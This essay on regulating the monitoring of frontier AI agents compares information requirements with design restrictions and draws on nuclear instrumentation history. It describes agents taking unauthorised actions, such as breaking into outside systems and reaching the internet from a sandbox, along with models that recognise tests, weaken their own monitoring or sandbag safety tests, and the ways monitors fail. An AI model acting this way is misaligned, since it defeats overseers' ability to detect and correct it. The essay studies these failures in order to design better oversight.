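# Specifying Monitoring of Frontier AI by Function: What Information Must Survive Severe Conditions

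## What a function-based monitoring requirement is

A function-based monitoring requirement specifies what information an overseer must receive, how accurate it must be and under what conditions it must still arrive, but lets whoever has to comply choose the equipment. For example, a nuclear reactor's fuel overheats if the cooling water falls below it, so a function-based rule might be "Tell the operator whether the fuel is covered." A rule such as "Install this gauge" specifies the equipment instead. Its advantage is that an inspector can check the gauge in a few minutes. But if the gauge sticks during an accident, the plant still complies with the equipment rule while violating the function-based one, because the operator isn't told whether the fuel is covered.

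Regulators and laboratories face this choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models increasingly work as agents, which take a goal and write code, run it and operate other software with little human attention between steps. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money directly, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. They also write that major regulators and developers agree that agents need real-time monitoring. There is much less agreement on what a monitoring rule should specify.

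### Three kinds of requirement

Safety engineering has long distinguished a system's requirements, which describe what it must do, from its specification, which describes how it will do it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws this distinction from long experience with aircraft and other critical systems. An autopilot's requirement might be to hold altitude within some range, and its specification would describe the sensors and software that achieve this. An assurance case is then the argument that all the work done on the system justifies enough confidence to put it into service.

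Rules for AI monitoring can apply at any of these points. A function-based requirement, which regulators also call "performance-based", might require that whenever an agent acts outside its permissions, a human responder knows within fifteen minutes which agent acted and on what system, even if the agent has noticed the monitor. A design-based requirement, which regulators call "prescriptive", mandates or forbids a way of building or training the system, for instance by requiring developers to keep a model's reasoning in readable text. An argument-based requirement obliges the developer to make and defend a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable. This document is usually called a safety case. *Updates on AISI's work*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe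 in a particular setting.

Real rules mix the three. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that natural persons "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. "Effectively" points to a function but gives no measure of success, and "natural persons" settles part of the design. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which is closer to requiring an argument. Critics have complained that the European wording is vague. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) notes that proposals for human oversight typically leave open what it should consist of. A function-based rule is also vague if it doesn't state the required accuracy, the deadline and the conditions under which it applies.

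Specifying the right function is also hard. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to requirements that did not cover every hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, nobody had properly addressed the danger of a fault in a single sensor. Similarly, a monitor could deliver exactly the information a rule requires and still miss dangerous behaviour of a type nobody listed.

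### How developers monitor agents today

An agent works in a loop. The model writes reasoning, calls a tool (a command, a web request, an edit to a file), reads the result and reasons again. A monitor is a person, program or AI model, very often a language model, that examines evidence about this activity and returns a verdict or an alert. The evidence it examines is its signal. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors in training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models.

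Monitors of AI agents have four signals to work with:

- The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before or between its answers and actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, treats it as a promising place to look for an intent to misbehave, and also as a fragile one.
- Actions and system records cover what the agent did: its tool calls, the files it changed, its messages to other agents, and the network logs that other software keeps about it.
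- Self-reports are the model's own account of its conduct, from the summary attached to a piece of finished code to a "confession" that a developer has trained it to give.
- Activations are the numbers computed inside the neural network while it processes an input. A probe, a small classifier trained on them, can look for a property such as deception without reading any of the text.

OpenAI provides the clearest example of how a developer combines them. It described its internal system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) on 29 October. The system has four layers, each using more resources than the one before. The first uses activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to miss little, at the expense of many false alarms. A model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised action or attempts to manipulate an evaluation.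 If it finds something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can go through the transcripts and run code in an isolated environment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* adds that internal coding traffic and the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model after each of the agent's turns. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes a last automated step for sensitive work, in which the system compares the transcript with network records before determining whether to alert a person.

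Human reviewers see little of the traffic, and they see it late. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported in June on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. The analysis found that human reviewers at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week from the company's internal monitoring. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed coding agents' sessions only after they had ended, in OpenAI's case about half an hour later, so a warning could come after colleagues had merged the code. OpenAI has since been moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes while an agent works.

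### Watching, blocking and investigating

Whether half an hour is too late depends on what the monitoring is for.

Monitoring during use is meant to get a person involved while they can still act. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The training run was still going. For this purpose, an early, rough alert is more useful than a full explanation the next day.

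To block an action, a monitor must judge it before it takes effect. The monitor has seconds at most, it can use only what the agent has done so far, and each false alarm stops legitimate work. Real-time classifiers on a model's outputs can also add over 20% to the cost of running it, according to an Anthropic finding cited by Srikumar and Nguyen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards separately from monitoring, and rule-writers would do well to separate them too, because a system that is adequate for one can be useless for the other.

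Investigating an incident afterwards can take weeks and depends on complete records that the agent could not alter. On 28 July 2026, during a routine test of models' hacking skills, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the inquiry that followed found that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The transfers were enough to raise the alarm, but on their own they could hardly have shown what the agents had been trying to do.

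Much writing on the subject uses "oversight" for all of these purposes. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) instead distinguishes control from oversight. Control is operational and acts before or during the system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of management and policy, and aims to detect failures, remedy them, or give people reasons to avoid future ones. Under these definitions, blocking is control and investigation is oversight, but monitoring during use does not fit neatly into either category. The paper classes an automatic anomaly alarm as preventive oversight, and notes that the alarm prevents a failure only if the person who receives it has a control to use.

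A function-based requirement to deliver information therefore reduces harm only if someone has the authority, means and time to act on it, and some systems leave no time. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, where live human oversight means little because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. They conclude that some deployments may allow no meaningful supervision, so a developer who relies on supervision must argue that it is sufficient for the risk involved. On this view, an information requirement always needs such an argument.

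The information needed also depends on who receives it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time overseers, who correct single outputs, developers, who watch for drift over many cases, and compliance officers, who enforce legal duties. In their medical example, a radiologist needs to know about an error in one patient's report, while the tool's designer needs to know the pattern of errors over weeks.

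### Misses and false alarms

Recall and false-alarm rate measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of cases of misbehaviour it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,020 agent sessions in a day and the agent misbehaves in 20 of them. A monitor flags 16 of those 20, so its recall is 80%. It also flags 200 of the 10,000 harmless sessions, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Reviewers therefore receive 216 alerts, of which only 16, or about one in thirteen, are real, and the monitor misses four bad sessions, even though both rates sound respectable.

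This arithmetic is the reason for monitoring in layers. If a second, more careful monitor discards 190 of the false alerts and one of the real ones from the original 216, people receive 25 alerts, of which 15 are genuine. Recall falls to 75%, because a later layer can lose real cases but cannot recover any that the first layer never passed on. OpenAI guards against this by also sending the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes have cleared. In the example, this sample would contain about 490 sessions a day and one of the missed cases about every five days. It would slowly show how good the probes are, but would offer little protection on any given day.

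A rule that required only "80% recall" would leave coverage, remedies and the method of measuring recall unspecified. Where nothing better exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: the share of activity the monitor covers, the share of failures it detects in that activity (its recall), and the share of detected failures that someone remedies. With 90% coverage, 80% recall and remedies for half the detected failures, the product is 36%. Nobody knows how many real failures a day of live traffic contains, so developers estimate recall on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that those cases resemble the failures the monitor needs to catch.

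### Severe conditions

Nuclear engineers define a "design basis", the worst circumstances a plant has to cope with. Advocates of information requirements take as their precedent the nuclear rules on accident instruments, which apply this idea to gauges. For AI, severe conditions are the four situations in which monitoring matters most and is also most likely to fail.

The system may act outside its authority, as in the UK AISI case. It may also detect that it is being monitored. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, so a monitor's score on staged cases may overstate how well it works. The system may run at great scale. At a thousand times the traffic, the monitor in the example above produces 216,000 alerts a day, and Srikumar and Nguyen argue that even logging every reasoning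 step and tool call becomes impractical for a large deployment. Finally, the system may be able to affect the monitoring itself. Agents inside the laboratories write and run code that reaches production infrastructure, and potentially the systems that train and evaluate later models. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe a slow form of this that needs no bad intent, in which an agent's consistent blind spots gradually become part of the tests meant to catch them.

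These conditions can occur together, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. An important difference from a reactor accident is that an AI agent may work out what its monitor reads, whereas heat and steam may ruin a gauge regardless of what it is for.

### Where the positions divide

Hardly anyone in this debate opposes monitoring. The disagreement depends on four factual questions, and answering them would largely settle the choice between the kinds of rule.

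One question is which signals will hold up. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that oversight now depends on properties of AI systems, such as readable reasoning, that happen to hold today but are likely to erode. If that is right, a rule that specifies only the information required may one day be impossible to meet because no signal can carry that information, which would strengthen the case for restricting how developers build models.

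Another question is whether anything inside a model can be measured stably enough to rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that reactor protection uses limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow, without detailed sensing of the core. It is an open question whether AI has comparable quantities, inside or outside the model.

Several monitors count as independent safeguards only if no single cause can disable them all. A laboratory whose AI agents help write its monitoring code has to show that its monitors meet this condition.

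The last is whether anyone can demonstrate compliance. Engineers normally show that a system meets its requirements by understanding how it works in every circumstance, but Bloomfield and Rushby say this is seldom feasible for machine-learned behaviour. A function-based rule therefore requires proof of performance in the conditions that are hardest to recreate in a test.

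## The case for requiring information, and its nuclear precedent

The main precedent for function-based monitoring requirements comes from two reactor accidents. In both, the plant had many instruments, but the operators did not know whether water covered the fuel. US regulators responded with rules about what a plant's staff must be able to find out during an accident. Over four decades, these rules moved from listing instruments towards stating the information needed, although regulators continued to specify some of the equipment.

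### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. About ten seconds later, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close. The control system cut the current that held the valve open, and a light on the control panel went out, but the valve had stuck open.

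The plant's engineers had wired the light to that current. When the light was off, it showed that the control system had ordered the valve shut, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone closed a second valve in the same pipe, and about half of the core melted.

Other instruments might have corrected the operators' mistake, but each had a flaw. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which suggested an open valve, but the valve had leaked slightly for weeks and the operators were used to high readings there. No gauge measured the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into that tank, which led them to conclude that the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling. Temperature sensors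 at the top of the core still worked, but the plant's computer printed question marks for any reading above 700°F (about 370°C).

An inspector with a checklist would have found a valve light, a level gauge and temperature sensors, all in place and working. But the light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The gauge accurately measured the level in the pressuriser, but that level no longer tracked the level in the core. The temperature display covered only the range its designers had expected. An AI company would repeat the mistake with the light if it logged that it had revoked an agent's credentials without checking whether the agent could still log in.

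### From a list of instruments to criteria for choosing them

Since 1971, US federal design criteria have required instruments that monitor a plant over the ranges expected in accidents as well as in normal operation. This requirement is function-based but very loose, because it doesn't specify which accidents to expect or what operators will need to know during them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first issued Regulatory Guide 1.97, on accident instruments, in 1975. After Three Mile Island, it issued a more detailed revision in December 1980. The revision contained long tables of "variables", the quantities a plant should measure, with separate tables for the two main types of US reactor. Each variable had a measurement range and one of three quality categories. Category 1 instruments had to survive accident conditions, have a duplicate and run on backup power. Category 3 allowed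 good commercial equipment.

Even these tables left some choice. For the relief valve, a plant could measure the valve's position, or the flow or pressure in the pipe beyond it, as long as the operators could tell whether the valve was closed. The guide preferred sensors that measure the desired quantity directly, and accepted an indirect measurement only where analysis showed that the result would be unambiguous. The valve light at Three Mile Island would not have met this standard. The guide was not law, so a plant's owner could use another method after showing that it satisfied the underlying regulation.

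Fixed tables suit the reactor designs they were written for. A new reactor that cools itself without pumps may not need an entry on pump flow, and may need to measure something the tables omit. The NRC therefore turned to IEEE 497, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, in Revision 4 (2006). Under this standard, the designer uses the plant's accident analysis and emergency procedures to work out which decisions the operators will face, then selects the variables that inform those decisions instead of following a fixed list. Revision 5 (2019) endorsed the standard's 2016 edition, with some exceptions.

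IEEE 497 classifies variables by how staff will use them, and a variable's class determines how strict the requirements for its instrument are.

| Class | What the variable is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Planned actions that operators must take by hand because no automatic system will | Level in a water tank, where operators must switch to another source before it empties |
| B | Judging whether the plant is maintaining its critical safety functions, such as core cooling | Temperature at the top of the core |
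| C | Detecting a breach, or a likely breach, of the barriers that hold in radioactive material | Pressure in the containment building |
| D | Checking that safety systems are working | Flow from an emergency pump |
| E | Tracking radioactive releases and radiation levels | Radiation in the plant's exhaust stack |
| F (added in 2016) | Recognising fuel damage and its effects | Hydrogen in the containment building |

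Anyone writing a monitoring rule can use the classes to decide how good each instrument has to be. If an operator must act by hand and nothing else will do the job, a wrong reading can be disastrous. The AI counterpart of a Class A variable would be whatever a responder must know to cut off the right agent. A much poorer instrument could suffice for a weekly count of minor rule-breaking.

The move to criteria came about 25 years after the 1980 tables, and the NRC intended it mainly for new plants. Many operating US reactors still follow the older tables. This history can support either side of the AI debate. Regulators moved away from fixed lists as designs diversified, but only after long experience with a fairly stable technology, when engineers already knew most of what belonged on the list.

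### Fukushima, 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off nearly all electrical power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. Two different failures of information followed, one involving the reactors and one involving the pools that stored used fuel.

The water gauge on the Unit 1 reactor compared two columns of water. The reference column stood in a pipe outside the reactor vessel and was supposed to stay full. The second column was the water in the vessel itself. A sensor measured the difference in pressure between them, and the gauge calculated the water level by subtracting this difference from the known height of the full reference column.

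Suppose the reference column is 10 metres tall and the water in the vessel stands at 3 metres. The difference is 7 metres, and the gauge correctly reads 10 − 7 = 3. If heat then boils away 5 metres of the reference column, the difference shrinks to 5 − 3 = 2 metres, and the gauge reads 10 − 2 = 8, although the water in the vessel is still at 3 metres.

Something like this happened at Unit 1. On the evening of the accident, workers connected temporary batteries to the gauge and got a reading about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. Later reconstructions indicate that the water had already dropped below the fuel and that the core was melting. In May, after recalibrating the gauge, workers found the water more than five metres below the top of the fuel. The gauge's design assumed that its reference column would stay full, but it did not during the accident. If the gauge had failed completely,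 the operators would at least have known that they did not know the water level, but instead they had a plausible and reassuring number.

The plant's staff had no reliable readings from the storage pools. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses with Regard to Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (EA-12-051, 2012) describes what followed. The Unit 4 pool contained a full reactor core's worth of recently used fuel and had the highest heat load of the six pools. Responders feared that it had boiled dry and that the overheated fuel was producing hydrogen. They used helicopters, water cannons and concrete-pumping trucks to refill the pools, which diverted people and attention from other emergencies. Later analysis found that the water in the Unit 4 pool had never dropped below the top of the fuel.

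So the danger that took up so much effort did not exist. The NRC judged that the missing information also left decision-makers with a poor understanding of possible radiation releases. This matters for AI because the usual argument for monitoring is that misbehaviour might otherwise be missed. At Fukushima, a false fear about the pools did harm, and reliable confirmation that the fuel was covered would have been as valuable as an alarm.

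### What the NRC ordered

The level gauges in US plants' pools met the rules then in force, but they typically covered only a narrow band around the normal water level. The NRC concluded that they might be useless in an event worse than the plants' design basis, and in March 2012 it ordered the operators of every US power reactor to install better instruments.

The order's central demand is functional. Trained staff must have a reliable indication that lets them identify three water levels:

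- At the highest, there is enough water to run the pool's normal cooling system. Staff can concentrate on keeping that system going, or on restoring its power.
- At the middle level, there is enough water to shield a person standing on the deck above the pool. Below it, a supervisor can no longer safely send people in with hoses and has to add water from a distance.
- At the lowest, water still covers the fuel, but staff should no longer put off adding more. The pool now competes with the reactors for people and pumps.

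A gauge marked only "normal" and "low" would not support these decisions. The NRC's post-Fukushima task force had recommended monitoring the pools' temperature and the radiation around them as well, but the order requires only the water level, which is enough for staff to make all three decisions.

The remaining requirements are meant to keep the readings reliable during an accident. The instruments must work reliably at the temperature, humidity and radiation of a boiling pool "for an extended period", and each plant must establish this through a strengthened quality-assurance process. This step, called qualification, addresses the kind of failure that misled the staff of Unit 1. The mountings must hold through the strongest earthquake the pool is designed to withstand. The primary and backup instruments must be independent of each other, and any that are permanently installed must have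 separate power supplies. Both must also be able to run on power from outside the plant's own electrical systems, such as batteries or portable generators, with enough capacity to last until off-site help is reasonably assured. They must remain accurate after a power cut or a change of power source, without recalibration.

The order also requires that staff be able to read the level, continuously or on demand, from the control room or another place that steam would not stop them from reaching. The design must allow routine testing and calibration. Each plant must maintain procedures for both and train its staff to use the instruments and connect the alternative power.

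### Why the order is a mixed case

Several of these requirements specify the design. Each plant must have a permanent, fixed primary instrument and a backup that may be fixed or portable. The order requires protection from flying debris and suggests using the corners and recesses of the pool's structure for this. A plant owner who could show that one very robust instrument performed as well as two would still have had to install two, unless the NRC granted relief.

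The order does not specify how to sense the water, and plants chose different technologies. Some installed radar that sends pulses down a probe into the water, and others used radar that sends pulses through the air and bounces them off the surface.

The mixture is sensible because performance in the worst case is hard to observe. On an ordinary day, a gauge with a separate power supply gives the same reading as a gauge without one, and nobody can boil a full pool to see which survives. The regulator therefore requires some features whose absence has caused trouble before. AI monitoring has the same difficulty, so an information requirement for AI would probably also have to include a few specific features, such as records that the monitored agent cannot alter.

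The NRC left further detail to guidance documents. *NEI 12-02* (2012), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, proposed a way to comply. It translated the order's descriptions of water levels into specific heights, placing the middle level about ten feet above the top of the fuel racks and the lowest within about a foot of it. In *Compliance with Order EA-12-051, Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2012), NRC staff endorsed this method, with exceptions and clarifications, as one acceptable way to comply.

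The order also allowed for unusual cases. An owner had twenty days to object, with justification, that a requirement was impossible, unnecessary or harmful at its plant. If a requirement would make the plant less safe, the owner could propose another way to achieve the same objective. Two reactors under construction at the Vogtle plant in Georgia already had suitable gauges in their certified design, so the NRC required only what was missing.

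In 2019 the NRC made the requirement permanent in its regulations but left out the order's list of design features. A later NRC guide describes the duty as providing a reliable means of remotely monitoring pool levels over a wide range, to support the staff's response to an extreme event. The design details are now in guidance, which again endorses the industry's method with exceptions. An AI regulator could likewise use law to specify the information it needs and guidance, which it can revise more quickly, to specify acceptable methods.

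Two facts about the order weaken it as a precedent. It gave operating plants nearly five years to comply, until the end of 2016 at the latest, while a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. The NRC also issued it without a full analysis of costs and benefits, because it lacked the information for one. It exempted itself from its usual rule on new requirements for existing plants, called the exemption highly exceptional, and relied on a qualitative judgement that the gauges would substantially improve safety. The value of information in a rare disaster is hard to quantify, and an AI regulator would face the same difficulty with much less history to draw on.

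### The general template

IEC/IEEE 63113, a 2021 international standard for spent fuel pool instruments, provides a more general way to write such a requirement. The specification for each instrument states its required range, accuracy, response time and operating time, which is how long it must keep working in accident conditions.

Engineers can derive these figures for a pool from physics. In a pool 12 metres by 10 whose fuel gives off two megawatts of heat, boiling evaporates about 76 tonnes of water a day and lowers the level by roughly two-thirds of a metre a day. If seven metres of water cover the fuel, the staff have about ten days before it is exposed, so a gauge that takes a minute to respond is easily fast enough. A leak would drain the pool sooner, so engineers would set the response time by the fastest credible leak.

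The table sets the pool's requirements beside a possible requirement for AI agents. The AI figures are illustrative.

| What the rule states | Spent fuel pool | AI agents at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to leave the pool, send people in or add water at once | Whether to let an agent continue, suspend it or shut down the whole run |
| Range | From the normal level down to the top of the fuel racks | From one agent exceeding its permissions to hundreds acting together |
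| Accuracy | Good enough to tell the three levels apart | 95% recall with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% |
| Response time | Minutes | A responder knows within 15 minutes |
| Operating time | Until help from off the site is reasonably assured | Until every affected agent has stopped and investigators have the records |
| Severe conditions | Boiling water, radiation, an earthquake and loss of plant power | Agents that know about the monitor, peak traffic and attempts to change the records |

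Filling in the right-hand column takes a few minutes, but justifying the numbers is much harder because nobody has an equivalent of the boiling calculation for how long an agent needs to do serious damage. A developer would have to estimate that time from past incidents and attack exercises, and the estimate would shrink as agents became faster and more capable. The accuracy row has the further problem that two reviewers may disagree about whether an agent misbehaved at all, whereas everyone agrees when a gauge is a foot out.

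Still, the template exposes omissions. The EU AI Act's "effectively" leaves nearly every row blank, and a bare recall figure fills half of one.

### Why the argument may be stronger for AI

The NRC found its fixed tables too rigid for new plants, even though reactors run for decades with much the same design. AI developers change their designs within months. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI had used a technique called "recurrent depth", or "looped Transformers", in part of its model Astra. A model using this technique passes the same text through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next piece of output. This makes the model more efficient, but also lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Developers could fully comply with a rule that prescribed how to read an older model's chain of thought, even as newer models' text carried less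 and less of their reasoning.

A fixed design rule can also target the wrong feature. Suppose a regulator banned loops. A network with 100 layers that runs half of them twice does 150 layers' worth of unwritten work between one word and the next. An ordinary network with 200 layers does more and contains no loop, so the rule would permit the deeper model and forbid the shallower one. The comparison is realistic, since *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some outside researchers who had been alarmed by the first reports were relieved. A rule limiting depth would be better, but the regulator would need to know in advance that depth was what mattered.

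The decline in monitorability may have causes other than architecture. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the weakening of chain-of-thought monitoring to models increasingly mixing their reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and being able to do more without written reasoning. If this is right, a ban on loops would have prevented little of the decline. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* questions whether gains in capability explain all of it and suggests that something else about the model or its training contributed. A regulator could enforce a minimum standard for monitorability while the cause is still disputed and even the developer is unsure of it.

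The other large advantage of an information requirement is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the monitor still works before using a new technique. A regulator who forbids a technique must first learn that it exists and then show why it is dangerous. The developer knows about it months earlier and has the model, training data and computing power to test it. The NRC did something similar when it required every plant to submit a plan explaining how it would comply, followed by progress reports every six months.

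Requiring information only works if silence or an inconclusive test counts as failure. If the regulator had to prove that the developer's monitor is inadequate, the requirement would lose most of its benefit, because the developer holds the evidence the regulator would need.

An information requirement also leaves room for better methods. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, quoted in the same commentary, argues that chain-of-thought monitoring is too brittle to build safety on, and that readable reasoning should not become a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break a useful tool before there is a replacement. A well-written information requirement could accommodate both views. A developer could give up readable reasoning only after showing that another signal delivered the same information equally well. As long as no other signal can do this, the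 requirement has the same effect as a ban on unreadable reasoning.

### Who is calling for bounds on outcomes

The clearest calls come from inside OpenAI. Micah Carroll, who works there on preparing for AI that improves itself, wrote after Astra's release that it should be in everyone's interest to agree on "shared bounds for monitorability". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that Carroll's argument is partly about competition, since a company that believes another has stopped caring whether its models can be monitored has a reason to stop caring too. Carroll also argues that no company should want very capable models that can do severe harm undetected. Carroll calls for agreement on acceptable "outcomes and practices", which leaves room for some restrictions on how developers work, but does not propose a numerical bound.

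Tomek Korbak, also at OpenAI, combines the two kinds of rule more openly. Korbak holds that a certain level of monitorability is necessary, which is a bound on an outcome. Korbak would also like the leading laboratories to commit never to train a frontier-scale model that is recurrent "or otherwise unmonitorable". That commitment names a design because of how the design would affect monitoring. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, takes the most purely functional position, that monitorability itself must survive by whatever means. Roon says that tools that read a model's internals will eventually provide it, and adds that this position is not the view of OpenAI's alignment team.

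Pachocki wants today's voluntary company policies to become "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Pachocki also writes that confidence in safety has to constrain how far companies scale their systems, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress. Such a bar would be broader than an information requirement, since it could also cover how well a model behaves. But a company that cannot monitor its models would have trouble showing that it had met the bar.

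OpenAI itself has gone part of the way. In the system card for Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, it promises not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit". Trade coverage such as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* contrasts this promise with the card's finding of a "substantial decrease". The promise specifies what must not get worse, but it doesn't name the limit or, as the nuclear template does, specify accuracy, response time or severe conditions, so an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had broken it.

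The promise also has an exception, since OpenAI would accept a loss beyond the limit if it had "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning other evidence that the model's good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Under this wording, a sufficiently good argument that the model is safe could replace information about what it is doing, whereas a nuclear plant may not drop its pool gauge by arguing that its pools are very unlikely to leak.

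Some of the measurements needed for a numerical limit already exist. OpenAI tests monitorability by measuring the recall of monitors given only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. A lower limit on the recall of the monitor given both would be close to a true information requirement, because it would not matter which signal carried the evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company now applies misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. Such a limit could therefore apply to a system already in use.

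The wider industry has endorsed something weaker than a bound. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends that developers use monitorability scores to guide their choice of algorithms, data and architectures. A developer might, for example, reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The brief accepts that other considerations may outweigh the score, whereas a bound would apply regardless of any gain in capability.

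O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that gains in capability cannot come at the expense of "scrutability". They published the essay in the legal outlet Lawfare on 18 November, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies. They are concerned that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Their principle is about an outcome and is stricter than the Forum's advice, because it allows no trade of scrutability for capability. A regulator could apply it through different kinds of rule, such as a minimum monitoring score or a ban on a technique that reliably makes models harder to scrutinise.

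Most of the people from OpenAI who made this argument wrote while the company was under heavy criticism for a design choice, and a bound on outcomes would have left that choice to the company. This doesn't make their argument wrong, and several of them also criticised the direction in which their own models were moving. But it is a reason for caution, and for having someone outside the company set the bound and run the tests.

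### The main objection

Water level is a physical quantity with a unit and one true value at any moment. A worker can check the gauge with a measuring pole, and engineers can lower the water by a foot and see whether the reading follows. "Misaligned intent" has none of these properties. Researchers disagree about what it means for a model to intend something, and they have no independent way to find the true answer. Under Regulatory Guide 1.97, an indirect measurement is acceptable when analysis shows that it is unambiguous. Every available measurement of an AI system's intent is indirect, and it would be difficult to show that any of them is unambiguous.

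Advocates can reply that the nuclear rules also cover things nobody measures directly. Operators judge core cooling from several readings, and Class B of IEEE 497 exists to support that judgement. An AI rule could similarly avoid the word "intent" and require information about which agent acted, on which system, and whether it had permission. Investigators can often establish these facts afterwards. The reply works best for misbehaviour that leaves a trace in a record. It is weaker for a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test, because the only visible event is a wrong answer and investigators need to know why the model gave it.

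The two cases also differ in timing. The NRC could order new gauges for old pools because the water was still there to measure. A developer who trains a model whose reasoning leaves no readable trace may find afterwards that no monitor can recover the missing information. An outcome test would then catch the problem only after the developer had paid for training and had a strong interest in passing. How serious this is depends on whether written reasoning, actions or internal activations can provide the information a monitor needs, as the water level does for a pool, and on whether they will continue to do so as models change.

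## The case for restricting how models are built and trained

A regulator that restricts how developers build and train models can avoid finding out too late that nobody can monitor a finished model. Supporters of this approach argue that nobody can yet measure monitorability well enough to set a threshold. Researchers have not settled which tasks to test, how hard to push a model to hide its reasoning, or what score would be high enough. They know more about which choices make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring, so supporters want developers to avoid those choices until a good measure exists. Developers would lose some efficiency if a restriction proved needless, but an industry that had built everything on models with unreadable reasoning would find it very expensive to go back.

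The two main candidates for such a rule are a limit on how much reasoning a model can do without producing text and a ban on training that rewards or punishes the chain of thought.

### Why a standard model has to write

Nearly all frontier models are transformers. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does some calculations and passes the results up to the next. A layer can do an enormous number of calculations at once, but the number of layers is fixed. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token just produced, which becomes part of the input for the next one.

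Suppose a puzzle takes 500 steps, each depending on the one before, and each layer of a model can do one step. A model with 100 layers can do at most 100 steps before it has to produce a token, so it must write down at least four intermediate results to finish the puzzle, and a monitor can read them.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) adds a second premise, that models learn to write from human text and so tend to use words with their ordinary meanings. People can therefore usually understand the chain of thought that a transformer has to use as working memory on hard enough tasks, though the incriminating part of the reasoning may still be missing from the text. Models also write down reasoning that they could have done without writing, but this is only a tendency that further training can change.

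Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of calculations a model can do between one piece of readable output and the next, where each calculation needs the result of the last. To measure it, they break every operation into steps with at most two inputs and count steps that can run in parallel as one. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds (four additions, then two, then one), so its depth is three.

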